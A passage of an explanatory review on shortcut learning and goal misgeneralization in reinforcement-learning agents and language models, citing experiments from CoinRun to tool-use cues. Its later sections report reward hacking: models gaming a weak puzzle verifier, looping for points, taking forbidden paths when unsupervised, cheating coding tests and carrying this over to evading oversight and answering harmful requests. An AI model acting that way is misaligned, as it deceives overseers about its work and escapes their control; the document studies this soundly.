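In the mazes, the cheese could appear within a region near the corner, and Koch and colleagues varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Location remained a proxy for the cheese until the region was large. Moving the cheese around within a small region contradicts the rule "go to the exact corner", but only cheese outside the region contradicts "go to the top right, then look for cheese". The randomly placed coins in CoinRun could be anywhere in the level, so even a few contradicted both kinds of rule.

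However, varying the coin's position within a limited region was enough in another CoinRun experiment. *coinrun videos*, a web page that accompanies Shah and colleagues' work, shows that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level goes for the coin wherever it is. An agent trained with the coin at the very end runs to the end, and the game times out. The page shows a random selection of games and gives no success rates. The result may differ from the mazes because a character running right passes most coins anyway, while a mouse often has to leave its route to reach the cheese.

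In a third game, the agent walks through a maze collecting keys and opening chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, but collecting a key earns nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could lead to a reward and was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. With six keys and three chests, for example, three of the keys are useless, and fetching them only delays the rewards.

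The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

Picking up every key worked throughout training, although collecting keys was an imperfect stand-in for the reward because an agent that did nothing else would have earned nothing. The agent may have learned to collect all the keys and then open the chests, which is a sensible plan when keys are scarce. A useful step towards the goal can become a shortcut if training never includes a case where the step is unnecessary.

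### Telling a wrong goal from lost ability

In CoinRun, Koch and colleagues distinguished a wrong goal from lost ability by counting games in which the agent reached the end without the coin separately from games in which it died or got stuck.

They also tried a more formal method, based on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues. It compares two explanations of a path through a grid. One is that something was heading for a particular square, with occasional random moves. The other is that a simple device was reacting in a fixed way to whatever lay directly in front of it. The better explanation makes the path less surprising, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the path's probability.

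| Path | Surprise if heading for a square | Surprise if a simple device | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after starting somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method separates the wandering path from the other three, but it gives the wrong goal and the right goal the same probability, so someone still has to check which square the path leads to. The team generated these paths by rule to imitate each kind of behaviour, so the table tests the method but provides no evidence about trained agents. The calculation is impractical in large games because they have too many possible goals.

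### Failing at an easier game

Another way to reveal a shortcut is to make a game easier while removing the cue the shortcut depends on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) did this with classic Atari games. The paper's software, HackAtari, changes a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs.

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that slide up and down. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can learn to position its own paddle by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Maps of which parts of the screen affect the agent's choices don't reveal this, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

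HackAtari tests for the shortcut by holding the opponent still while the ball is moving towards the agent. The software reads the ball's direction from the game's memory and keeps resetting the opponent's position to its previous value. The ball moves as before, and returning it is no harder for an agent that watches the ball.

The table gives some of the scores for Pong and Freeway. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and in the easier version all the cars have stopped. DQN, PPO and IMPALA are learning algorithms introduced between 2013 and 2018.

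| Player | Pong | Pong, idle opponent | Freeway | Freeway, stopped cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 27 | 0 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 31 | 7.6 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 33 | 35 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | 17.7 | 35.8 |
| Random moves | −20.6 | −20.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

The human scores come from a study of 128 people, who each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Their scores rose from the original to the variation on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in a bank-robbery game where police cars now chased the player constantly, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA did better than most of the other agents, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

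The Pong result is less impressive for people than it sounds, because they played so badly to begin with that their scores had little room to fall. Even after DQN and PPO collapsed, they scored only about three points less than people did. Freeway is a better comparison, because people started well behind the agents and finished far ahead of DQN and PPO. But everyone played the variation last, so some of the human improvement could be due to practice, and only about eight or nine people played each game.

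A failure at an easier game doesn't always reveal a shortcut either. The Pong variation removes one cue, so the reason for the failure is fairly clear, but an agent that scores 0 in Freeway may not know what to do because nothing on the screen is moving. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, DQN's score fell from 9,669 to 19, while the average human score rose from 460 to 2,431. But punching monkeys earned points in training, so an agent that relied on it was pursuing the reward it had been given, even if the game's designers wanted the player to rescue the joey.

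In Pong, the agent's design strongly affected how well it played against the idle opponent. One version of PPO, which received the screen as separate layers of objects, scored 19 in the ordinary game and 17 against the idle opponent. Another received a list of the objects and their exact positions, including the ball's, but still relied on the opponent. Its score fell from 19 to −20, below even that of the version that learned from raw pixels.

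### Habits that create their own cues

In Pong, the programmers linked the opponent to the ball, and in CoinRun, the designers put the coin at the end of the level. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how an agent can create such a link through its own routine, an effect the paper calls *policy confounding*.

The main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, a green or purple signal shows which goal is correct. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the correct goal, and loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one and 0.1 points for each step. It observes its position throughout but sees the signal only once, so it has to remember it.

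At first the agent wanders, so its location reveals little about the signal. Later it settles into taking an upper route after a green signal and a lower route after a purple one. Its location then indicates which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still choose the right goal every time by location alone.

As the agent improves, it sees less evidence against the shortcut, even though the maze stays the same. If it takes the matching route 60% of the time early in training, its location points to the wrong goal in the other 40% of attempts. Once it takes the matching route 99% of the time, this conflict share falls to 1%.

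Suau and colleagues define the problem by comparing what an agent observes with what would happen if someone intervened. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the situation $s$ that the agent still uses, such as its location, and let π be its policy. The policy confounds the agent's view of the task if, for some situation and action $a$,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a).$$

The left side is the reward when the agent reaches that location by following its own policy. The right side is the reward when someone puts it there, whatever the signal was. An agent that follows its routine always earns 1 point at the green goal. If someone places it there, it may gain a point or lose one. (The full definition also covers differences in what happens next, as well as in reward.)

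To test this, Suau and colleagues trained agents in the ordinary maze and tested them in one where a patch of ice made them slip from one route to the other. An agent that remembered the signal could still reach the right goal. With PPO, scores in both mazes rose at first, but scores in the icy maze then fell as the agents settled into their routines.

This decline is good evidence that training strengthened the shortcut. The agents handled the ice better earlier in training, and further practice on their own routes made them worse. A single test at the end could not have ruled out that they had never been able to cope with the ice.

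DQN did well in both mazes long after it had found the best routes. PPO learns only from an agent's latest attempts, while DQN also learns from a store of older ones. A store of 100,000 experiences still included some from early wandering, when location was a poor guide to the signal. When the store held only 10,000, newer attempts soon replaced the old ones, and scores in the icy maze fell.

Random moves can also keep the evidence varied. When random actions replaced 20% of PPO's choices, its score in the icy maze no longer fell. Random actions didn't solve the problem in another task, where the agent had to fetch a key near the left end of a corridor and open a door at the right end. The agent couldn't see whether it had the key. In training it always started at the left, so it already had the key by the time it neared the door. When it started near the door in the test, it acted as though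 it had the key.

These mazes are tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic tasks. But they cite earlier cases in which agents estimated their progress from a timer, their own posture or their previous actions. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five studies with evidence of policy confounding.

### When the agent seems to prefer a colour

The tests so far check for one suspected shortcut at a time. When training leaves several goals possible, a single choice between two objects can be misleading. For example, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a yellow line, and it then usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape.

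Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original test favoured the gem. The agent saw a greatly shrunken picture, in which lines were invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The researchers built simpler mazes in which both objects were always visible, then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines an agent's initial settings and the mazes it sees. Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

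But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. The format of the agents' visual input can explain this, but a general preference for yellow can't. Each agent received the picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line in the green grid couldn't see a red line there, so it went to the gem. It could see a green line, which also had the familiar shape. An agent that used the red grid would miss the green line and choose the gem.

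Either grid was good enough in training, and the random seed largely determined which one an agent used. This explanation is incomplete, because in mazes with black backgrounds, agents' choices between green and red lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the random seed. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated well. A researcher who tested ten agents would probably not have found one like it.

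### Measuring a whole set of preferences

Brown and Young, whose maze agents learned to reach objects such as red crosses, tested many more choices. They ran each agent in 100 mazes for every pair of objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to reach, and also recorded when it reached neither object. These tests can show whether an agent has consistent preferences at all, which a choice between one gem and one line can't show.

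They gave each object a score $V$, as chess organisers do with players, so that an agent would choose object A over object B with probability

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

An object that scores 200 points more than another should be preferred about 76% of the time. If an agent preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, no set of scores could describe it well. Brown and Young worked out the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used those scores to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct in 89.7% of cases. The reward had not required the agents to rank objects they had never had to choose between.

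An agent could have a consistent ranking without a sophisticated goal, simply by moving towards whatever produced the strongest response in its network. But the ranking makes the effects of training easier to measure. For example, an agent trained first to reach blue diamonds and then to reach crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds after the second stage, although that stage no longer rewarded either.

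To check that the first stage was responsible, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in the feature being tested. For example, they might replace a blue object in the first stage with a red one and measure how much less the agent later valued blue. On average, features that appeared only in the first stage scored much higher than they did without that training. The preference came from earlier training and persisted through a second stage that did nothing to discourage it.

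Training also affected preferences for features that were never part of the goal. In the model Brown and Young fitted to the choices, learning to value rings made an agent value crosses less. Agents trained on a wider variety of features tended to pursue more kinds of object, while narrowly trained agents ignored most kinds. A test that forces agents to choose between two objects would hide this difference.

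Brown and Young used one type of network and one learning algorithm, and trained only one agent per training history. This is a limitation because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the random seed alone can change what an agent prefers. The experiment included many similar histories, which partly makes up for this, so the averages are more trustworthy than the ranking of any single agent.

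## Do language models learn to act on misleading cues?

A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so a cue unrelated to the task may already influence its behavior. Because researchers can copy a model, they can tell much more easily than with a person whether training strengthened a shortcut or merely left an existing one in place.

### A label that triggers a web search

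Yang and colleagues trained their tool-using model on 500 factual questions, which a web search usually helps to answer, and 500 hard maths problems, where running Python code is more useful. In each run they attached a cue to every question of one type and none of the other. They used the web-index label, a tag reading "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between a pair of tags. None of these cues affects whether a question needs a search.

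The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the model's attempts at the same question. Here the model made eight attempts at each question, and each attempt $i$ earned a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method then gives each attempt an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

and makes whatever the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and whatever it wrote in the others less likely.

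Suppose a model searches in four of its eight attempts at a factual question, and gets three of those right but only one of the other four. The average reward is 0.5. Attempts with a search average 0.25 above that and attempts without one average 0.25 below, so the model becomes more likely to search on similar questions. The calculation doesn't determine whether those are other factual questions or other questions with the same label. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Training therefore doesn't correct a pointless search on a maths problem as long as the model still gets the answer right.

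The table shows the search rate on maths problems with each cue minus the rate without it, in percentage points. The hard problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the school-level problems came from a different one.

| Cue | Hard problems, trained without cue | Hard problems, trained with cue | School problems, trained without cue | School problems, trained with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
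| Web-index label | −0.3 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +39.2 |
| Answer-tag instruction | +1.5 | +21.7 | +1.8 | +9.5 |
| REFERENCE tag | +1.0 | +7.7 | +1.4 | +20.1 |

Before training, none of these cues changed the search rate by more than 0.4 points, so training created the shortcut in all three cases.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model use tools more in general. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for correct final answers on maths problems raised its tool use from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of calls per problem. Subtracting the rate of tool use without the cue from the rate with it removes any such general increase. In any case, the models that Yang and colleagues trained with a search cue searched on at most 2.7% of maths problems when the cue was missing.

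Unlike the web-index label, the answer-tag instruction clearly lowered accuracy. The model trained with that instruction solved 93.4% of school problems without it and 81.6% with it. Searching can't explain all of this 11.8-point drop, because the model searched on only 9.5% of the problems with the instruction.

### Which cues take hold

Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, attaching programming cues, such as a "CODE" tag or the header of a programming notebook, to the maths problems and testing whether these cues made the model run Python on factual questions. The largest increase in Python use was 5.2 points, and models trained without any cue showed increases just as large.

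The two tools differed in how much the model had learned about them. Over training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. Yang and colleagues infer that a cue takes hold only when the model has learned to use the associated tool well. But the programming cues might simply have been weaker, so they swapped the cues to check:

| | Search-like cue | Programming cue |
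|---|---|---|
| Attached to factual questions, which the model learned | up to +39.2 | up to +3.5 |
| Attached to maths problems, which it didn't | up to +2.2 | up to +5.2 |

Each figure is the largest increase in unnecessary tool calls when the cue appeared on the other type of question. The increase was large only when the model was learning the task and the cue suited the tool.

"Competence" may not be the right word for the first condition. GRPO strengthens a behaviour only when attempts that include it receive higher rewards than attempts that don't. If running Python made little difference to the model's success on maths, training had nothing to strengthen, with or without a cue. The delta rule implies the same, since a cue gains weight only while there is still an error to correct. One test would be to start with a model that already searches well whenever a search is needed. The model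 should still come to rely on the label if competence matters, but the label should have little effect if learning is what matters.

Models can also learn to rely on a cue that has no relevant meaning. In *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), models learned through reinforcement learning to match people's average ratings of image quality. During training, a cue in the prompt was either correlated with the rating or independent of it. Some cues described the image's source or hinted at a number, while others were meaningless, such as an arbitrary letter A or B. For all four cues, models trained with a correlated cue did better than those trained with an independent one while the cue stayed reliable, but worse when the experimenters reversed it. With the source descriptions, reversal reduced the correlation between the model's ranking and people's from 0.881 to −0.027, so the ratings were no longer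 useful.

The same experiment shows unusually clearly whether training strengthened a shortcut or only failed to remove it, because the model already responded to the source descriptions and number hints before training. Independent training, which often contradicted the shortcut, almost eliminated this response, reducing a measure of each cue's effect to below 0.01. Correlated training, which agreed with the shortcut, increased the effect to more than 1.3. Without the meaningless cues at test time, models with correlated training did as well as those with independent training, so they had also learned to judge the images but followed the cue when it was present.

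### How much contradiction it takes

Yang and colleagues varied how reliably the answer-tag instruction accompanied factual questions. The first column shows what share of the training questions with this instruction required a search.

| Cue goes with search | Extra searches, hard problems | Extra searches, school problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
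| 70% | +0.0 | +0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | +0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect persisted when 20% of the marked questions contradicted the shortcut, but disappeared when 30% did. By comparison, the CoinRun agents relied much less on their shortcut after training with only 2% of coins in random places. This may be because an agent that runs past a coin loses the reward for that level, while a model that searches unnecessarily can still get full marks. A question that contradicts the shortcut may therefore do little to discourage unnecessary searches.

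The sharp drop between 80% and 70% needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Every result comes from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), and each condition comes from a single run of 30 training steps. At 64 questions per step, each run covers the training set less than twice. Longer training might remove the shortcut at 80%, or allow it to form at 70%.

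An older experiment suggests that the amount of contradiction needed depends on how easily the model can detect each feature. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews. They rewarded it for positive text if the prompt had a target feature, and for negative text otherwise. In one task, each prompt began with a score out of ten, and the target feature was a score above 6. The shortcut was to look for the word "review" after the score.

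Cruz and colleagues call a feature extractable if the model represents it simply enough to detect it easily. To measure this, they trained a classifier to recognise the feature and calculated its minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the right labels to someone who already has the inputs. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits. The relative extractability of the target is then

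$$\frac{\text{MDL(shortcut)}}{\text{MDL(target)}},$$

which is above 1 when the target is easier to detect than the shortcut. They also defined the evidence against the shortcut as the share of training prompts that contained the shortcut but not the target, which is the conflict share α.

With no conflict cases, the model did better on prompts that contained only one of the two features when the target was relatively easy to detect. The overshadowing formula predicts this if extractability is treated as salience. The model needed more conflict cases to learn to ignore the shortcut when the target was harder to detect, and none when the target was among the most extractable. It came to ignore the shortcut at an α of 1% in a task that depended on the words "film" and "movie", 5% in the score task, and 50% in a space-counting task.

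A model could ignore the shortcut without having learned the target. Training never included prompts with the target but without the shortcut, and adding conflict cases clearly improved performance on such prompts only in the score task. In the space-counting task at an α of 50%, the model even began to fail on prompts with both features. At that α, three-quarters of its training prompts called for negative text, and it seems to have learned to write negative text every time.

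Results are less consistent for other kinds of training. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared learning from example answers with two methods of learning from preferences. Performance often, but not always, fell when a misleading feature was present at a rate of 90% instead of 10%, and no method did best on every task.

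A model can also learn a shortcut from its own written steps. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), models learned to solve problems step by step, and the training problems contained a planted signal that agreed with the answer. The signal was either an earlier value the model could copy or whether the answer came at an odd or even position in the text. When the signal no longer agreed with the answer in the test problems, models that could read all their earlier steps often still followed it. A model that could read only the steps it currently needed was much more stable, because it couldn't see the signal.

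### Charging for unnecessary searches

Rewarding only the final answer leaves the choice of tool unsupervised, so Yang and colleagues added a penalty for unnecessary tool calls. For each call, a second language model received the question, the tool's name and the tool's input, and judged whether a competent model could have answered correctly without that tool. Each unnecessary call subtracted half a point, so two cancelled the reward for a correct answer.

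The penalty nearly eliminated the shortcut for all three search cues. The model searched on at most 0.3% of maths problems, with or without the cue. Its accuracy on school problems with the web-index label was 92.8%, compared with 83.0% for the model trained without the penalty. The penalty gave correct answers with a needless search a lower reward than correct answers without one, so the attempts no longer tied and GRPO could train the model on the difference.

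Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effects on maths problems, which never require a search. A model that had stopped searching would do just as well on these, so the results don't show that the model got better at deciding when to search. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, warn that a uniform penalty for tool use can discourage useful calls as well as wasteful ones. Their method penalises redundant calls mainly on easier questions, and includes attempts without tools in each group so that the model can learn when it doesn't need them. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it reduced tool calls by 18% to 25% in three comparisons and improved average performance by 7% to 10%.

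### Answers that satisfy the checker

In these experiments the reward for the final answer was accurate. But the program that checks answers is sometimes faulty, and a model can then earn full marks without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* using 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. A model reads a description of several trains and their cars, including whether each train is travelling east or west. It has to write a general rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

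Many different rules can be correct, so a simple checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether it gives the right direction for each one. But the answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" also passes, although it only repeats the directions given in the puzzle. With this checker, every puzzle is a congruent case, in which listing the trains' directions works as well as finding the rule.

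Helff and colleagues created conflict cases with Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, which renames every train and car, keeps their colours and other properties the same, and then checks the model's original answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The method requires only the model's final answer, so outsiders can use it on commercial models whose inner workings are secret.

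The table shows how many shortcuts some of the models produced out of 250 puzzles at each level. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
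| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these answers were plain lists. Others were lists worded as rules, such as that a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on through all the eastbound trains.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the other models trained without reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers took no shortcuts, so Helff and colleagues suspected that this kind of training was responsible. The comparison only partly supports them. They had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, two of the Olmo models had the training but took no shortcuts, and GPT-5 nano alone accounted for 368 of the 500 shortcuts. Difficulty clearly mattered too, since nearly all the shortcuts were on medium and hard puzzles. With more effort, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts, but the share of hard puzzles it properly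 solved also rose from 8% to 44%.

Better evidence comes from training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model in the same way except for the checker. With the simple checker, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together for about 250 steps. After that, only the score on the original puzzles kept rising, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. With the checker that renamed everything, the two scores almost matched throughout training. The simple checker therefore caused the model to learn the shortcut, at least in this one pair of runs.

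### Settling on the first thing that pays

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied models acting step by step in small grid worlds. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments from 2017, so that a language model could read the grid as text and choose a move. Several of these environments have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one, which measures what the designer wanted.

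In the Boat Race environment, the designer wants the agent to complete laps of a track, and the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also earn points by stepping on and off the same arrow repeatedly. In Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. Taking this path lowers the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden reward.

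Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These are approximate results for the 7-billion-parameter model. In Absent Supervisor, the later scores are from only two of the three runs because the third made little progress.

| | Observed, before | Observed, after | Hidden, before | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | −24 | +22 | −23 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | −50 | +25 | −56 | +10 |

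The untrained models had no comparable gap between the two scores, so training produced the gap. Training also raised the hidden scores, which means the models improved by the designer's standard, though much less than the observed reward suggested.

Çağatan and Zhao blame the model's early competence. A language model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward from the start, so nearly all its attempts use the same simple strategy. GRPO can only compare attempts the model makes, and if none of them is a full lap, it can't favour laps.

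Two attempted remedies, crediting individual steps instead of whole attempts and letting the model see more of its own history, made no difference. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the outcome. A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the shortcut, and with a larger one the model wrote nonsense.

However, exploration may not be the main problem in these two environments. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps of the Boat Race without any training on it and earned an observed reward of about 24, compared with about 22 for the looping model. A model that tried a full lap would therefore have earned only slightly more than by looping. In Absent Supervisor, a model that discovered the safe path would lose observed reward by taking it when nobody was watching.

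A third environment, Island Navigation, illustrates early lock-in better, because the reward the agent sees is also the designer's measure of success. The agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal because entering either one ends the episode. The agent loses a point for each step, so ending the episode quickly scored better than wandering around. Reaching the goal would have scored far higher, but the models settled on the water before learning that. The 14-billion-parameter model did learn to reach the goal in one run.

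### Room to move away from the starting model

Developers often limit how far reinforcement learning can change a model. Instead of maximising the reward $r$ alone, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{start}}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the model's choice of words now differs from that of the starting model, and β sets the price of each bit of difference. Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, asked what this limit does to shortcuts.

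Six models received rewards for following an accepted answer format as well as for being right. They wrote out their reasoning before answering when the format required it, but all six stopped doing so when a bare answer was also accepted. This generally made them less accurate. Across four tests, the stricter format gave better results in 21 of 24 comparisons, and one model scored 94.6% on school-level maths with it and 86.4% without it.

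Models also favored easier formats when Sanyal and colleagues rewarded three mutually exclusive formats equally. In another version of the experiment, a model could satisfy all three at once, and the hardest format earned four times as much reward as the easiest. The models still learned the easiest first and made progress on the others only later.

To test the effect of the limit, they trained one model with a β of 0.1 and another with a β of 0.3. The first moved far from its starting point and found the bare-answer shortcut. The second stayed closer and didn't find it, but also earned less reward. In a further run, the change came suddenly around step 600, when the model moved away from its starting point, its reward jumped and its answers became much shorter.

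This suggests that a model needs some freedom to develop a new shortcut, but two runs aren't enough to tell how much. Yang and colleagues didn't limit how far their model could move from its starting point. Çağatan and Zhao used a β of 0.01, and their models still looped, although the same value can have different effects in different set-ups. A tight limit also wouldn't help with a shortcut the starting model already has. The image-rating models responded to misleading hints before training, and holding them close to their starting point would tend to preserve that response.

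### Shortcuts from examples in a prompt

Language models can pick up a shortcut from a few worked examples in a prompt, without training in the usual sense. The model can infer the task from the examples and apply it to a new case. Its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, don't change, so whatever it picked up disappears with the prompt. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguish between shortcuts acquired from such examples and "instinctive" ones, which a model brings from earlier training. They suggest that the instinctive ones can make others easier to acquire.

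Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, put shortcuts in prompts with four examples. They asked models to judge whether a review was positive or negative, and added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to every example with one label. They then tested the models on reviews that contained the same sentence but deserved the other label. The table gives results for four models from the same family.

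| Model size (parameters) | Film reviews, normal accuracy | Change with misleading sentence | Product reviews, normal accuracy | Change with misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 90.1% | −21.8 | 90.1% | −49.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 86.1% | −27.4 | 89.3% | −58.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 93.5% | −23.6 | 89.0% | −49.2 |
| 13 billion | 96.0% | −33.7 | 92.3% | −34.6 |

Accuracy changed by less than 4 points when the sentence appeared in the test reviews but not in the examples, so the models had learned the shortcut from the prompt. In prompts with eight examples, putting the sentence in just one example lowered accuracy more than putting it in all four examples with the same label. Larger models lost more accuracy on film reviews, but the largest of these four models lost the least on product reviews, so the results only partly support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that larger models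 are more vulnerable.

When the examples in a prompt fit two features equally well, a model can also fall back on a preference it already had. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 examples in which two features always agreed. For instance, every positive review was about a film and every negative one about a restaurant. They then tested the models on 1,200 cases where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both models strongly favored classifying the reviews by sentiment rather than subject. On tasks that compared two pieces of text, the version that had not been trained to follow instructions tended to rely on superficial features, such as how many words the texts shared, while the instruction-trained version favored the intended features.

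Si and colleagues then replaced half the examples with conflict cases. A learner choosing between only two rules would be almost certain of the right one after eight such cases. When the intended rule used the less usual feature, the instruction-trained model followed that rule in 30.5% of test cases before the change and about 52% after. Adding a short explanation of which feature decided the label to each of the original examples instead raised the figure to about 64%, even though none of those examples contradicted the shortcut.

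*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models could often use new information more flexibly when it was in a prompt than when they learned the same information through further training. Further training worked better when the training data also included inferences the model had drawn with the information in a prompt. The experiments tested reasoning from new facts, so they don't show whether a shortcut learned from a prompt is easier to overcome than one learned in training.

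## Does a shortcut learned on one task appear on others?

A language model that learns a shortcut in training may also use it in other settings. The table orders these settings by how much they differ from training.

| What is new | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the items | The task and the cue | A CoinRun agent runs past the coin in new levels |
| The task | The cue | A model that learned to search when a factual question has a label also searches on labelled maths problems |
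| The task and the cue | Something grades the answer | A model that learned to get round the tests in coding tasks also writes letters to suit a crude scoring rule |

The last kind of transfer is the hardest to explain, because no particular cue or action carries over. The model would need to have learned something more general, such as working out how a grader will score its answer and tailoring the answer to score well. This kind also worries AI safety researchers most, since a trick that was harmless in training could then cause harm in use.

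### From one grader to another

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks with exploitable flaws in their grading. They then evaluated it on new coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. On programming puzzles, its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. On tasks that involved repairing real software, the rate rose only slightly.

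They also tested the model on School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 set of tasks in which the model writes a single reply to a prompt that reveals a crude grading rule. For example, the model might write a thank-you note knowing that the grader counts words like "grateful". Cheating rose slightly here too, though the model had already cheated often on these tasks before training. The habit carried over strongly to similar coding puzzles and weakly to tasks that had little in common with them.

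In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. On new requests in the maths form, the rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The rate rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code and barely for those rewritten as stories. Training encouraged this narrowness because the plain requests acted as conflict cases for any broader habit of answering harmful requests.

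Larger effects have appeared when the tasks kept the same format and only the stakes changed. In one experiment, researchers used a language model to generate 8,993 short scenarios. Each scenario described how the reward would be calculated and clearly prohibited exploiting any flaw. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to exploit flaws in scenarios where this did only minor harm. The model's success rate at exploiting flaws then rose from 28% to 78% in scenarios where doing so would cause serious harm. Fine-tuning only on scenarios without oversight also raised its success rate in scenarios where it had to evade oversight, from 23% to 50%.

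The model already exploited some of these flaws before training, but training clearly made it do so more. It is harder to tell how general this learning was, because every scenario had a similar structure and described its own scoring. That description could have served as a familiar cue.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a 2026 study with more varied tasks. In one, the model graded its own answers with only occasional audits. In another, the grader scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference text. Models that had learned to exploit one task could often exploit another without further training, or found its flaw sooner. A second model trained on an exploiting model's outputs also picked up the tendency. The account gives no rates, so it is evidence that exploiting transfers but doesn't show how much.

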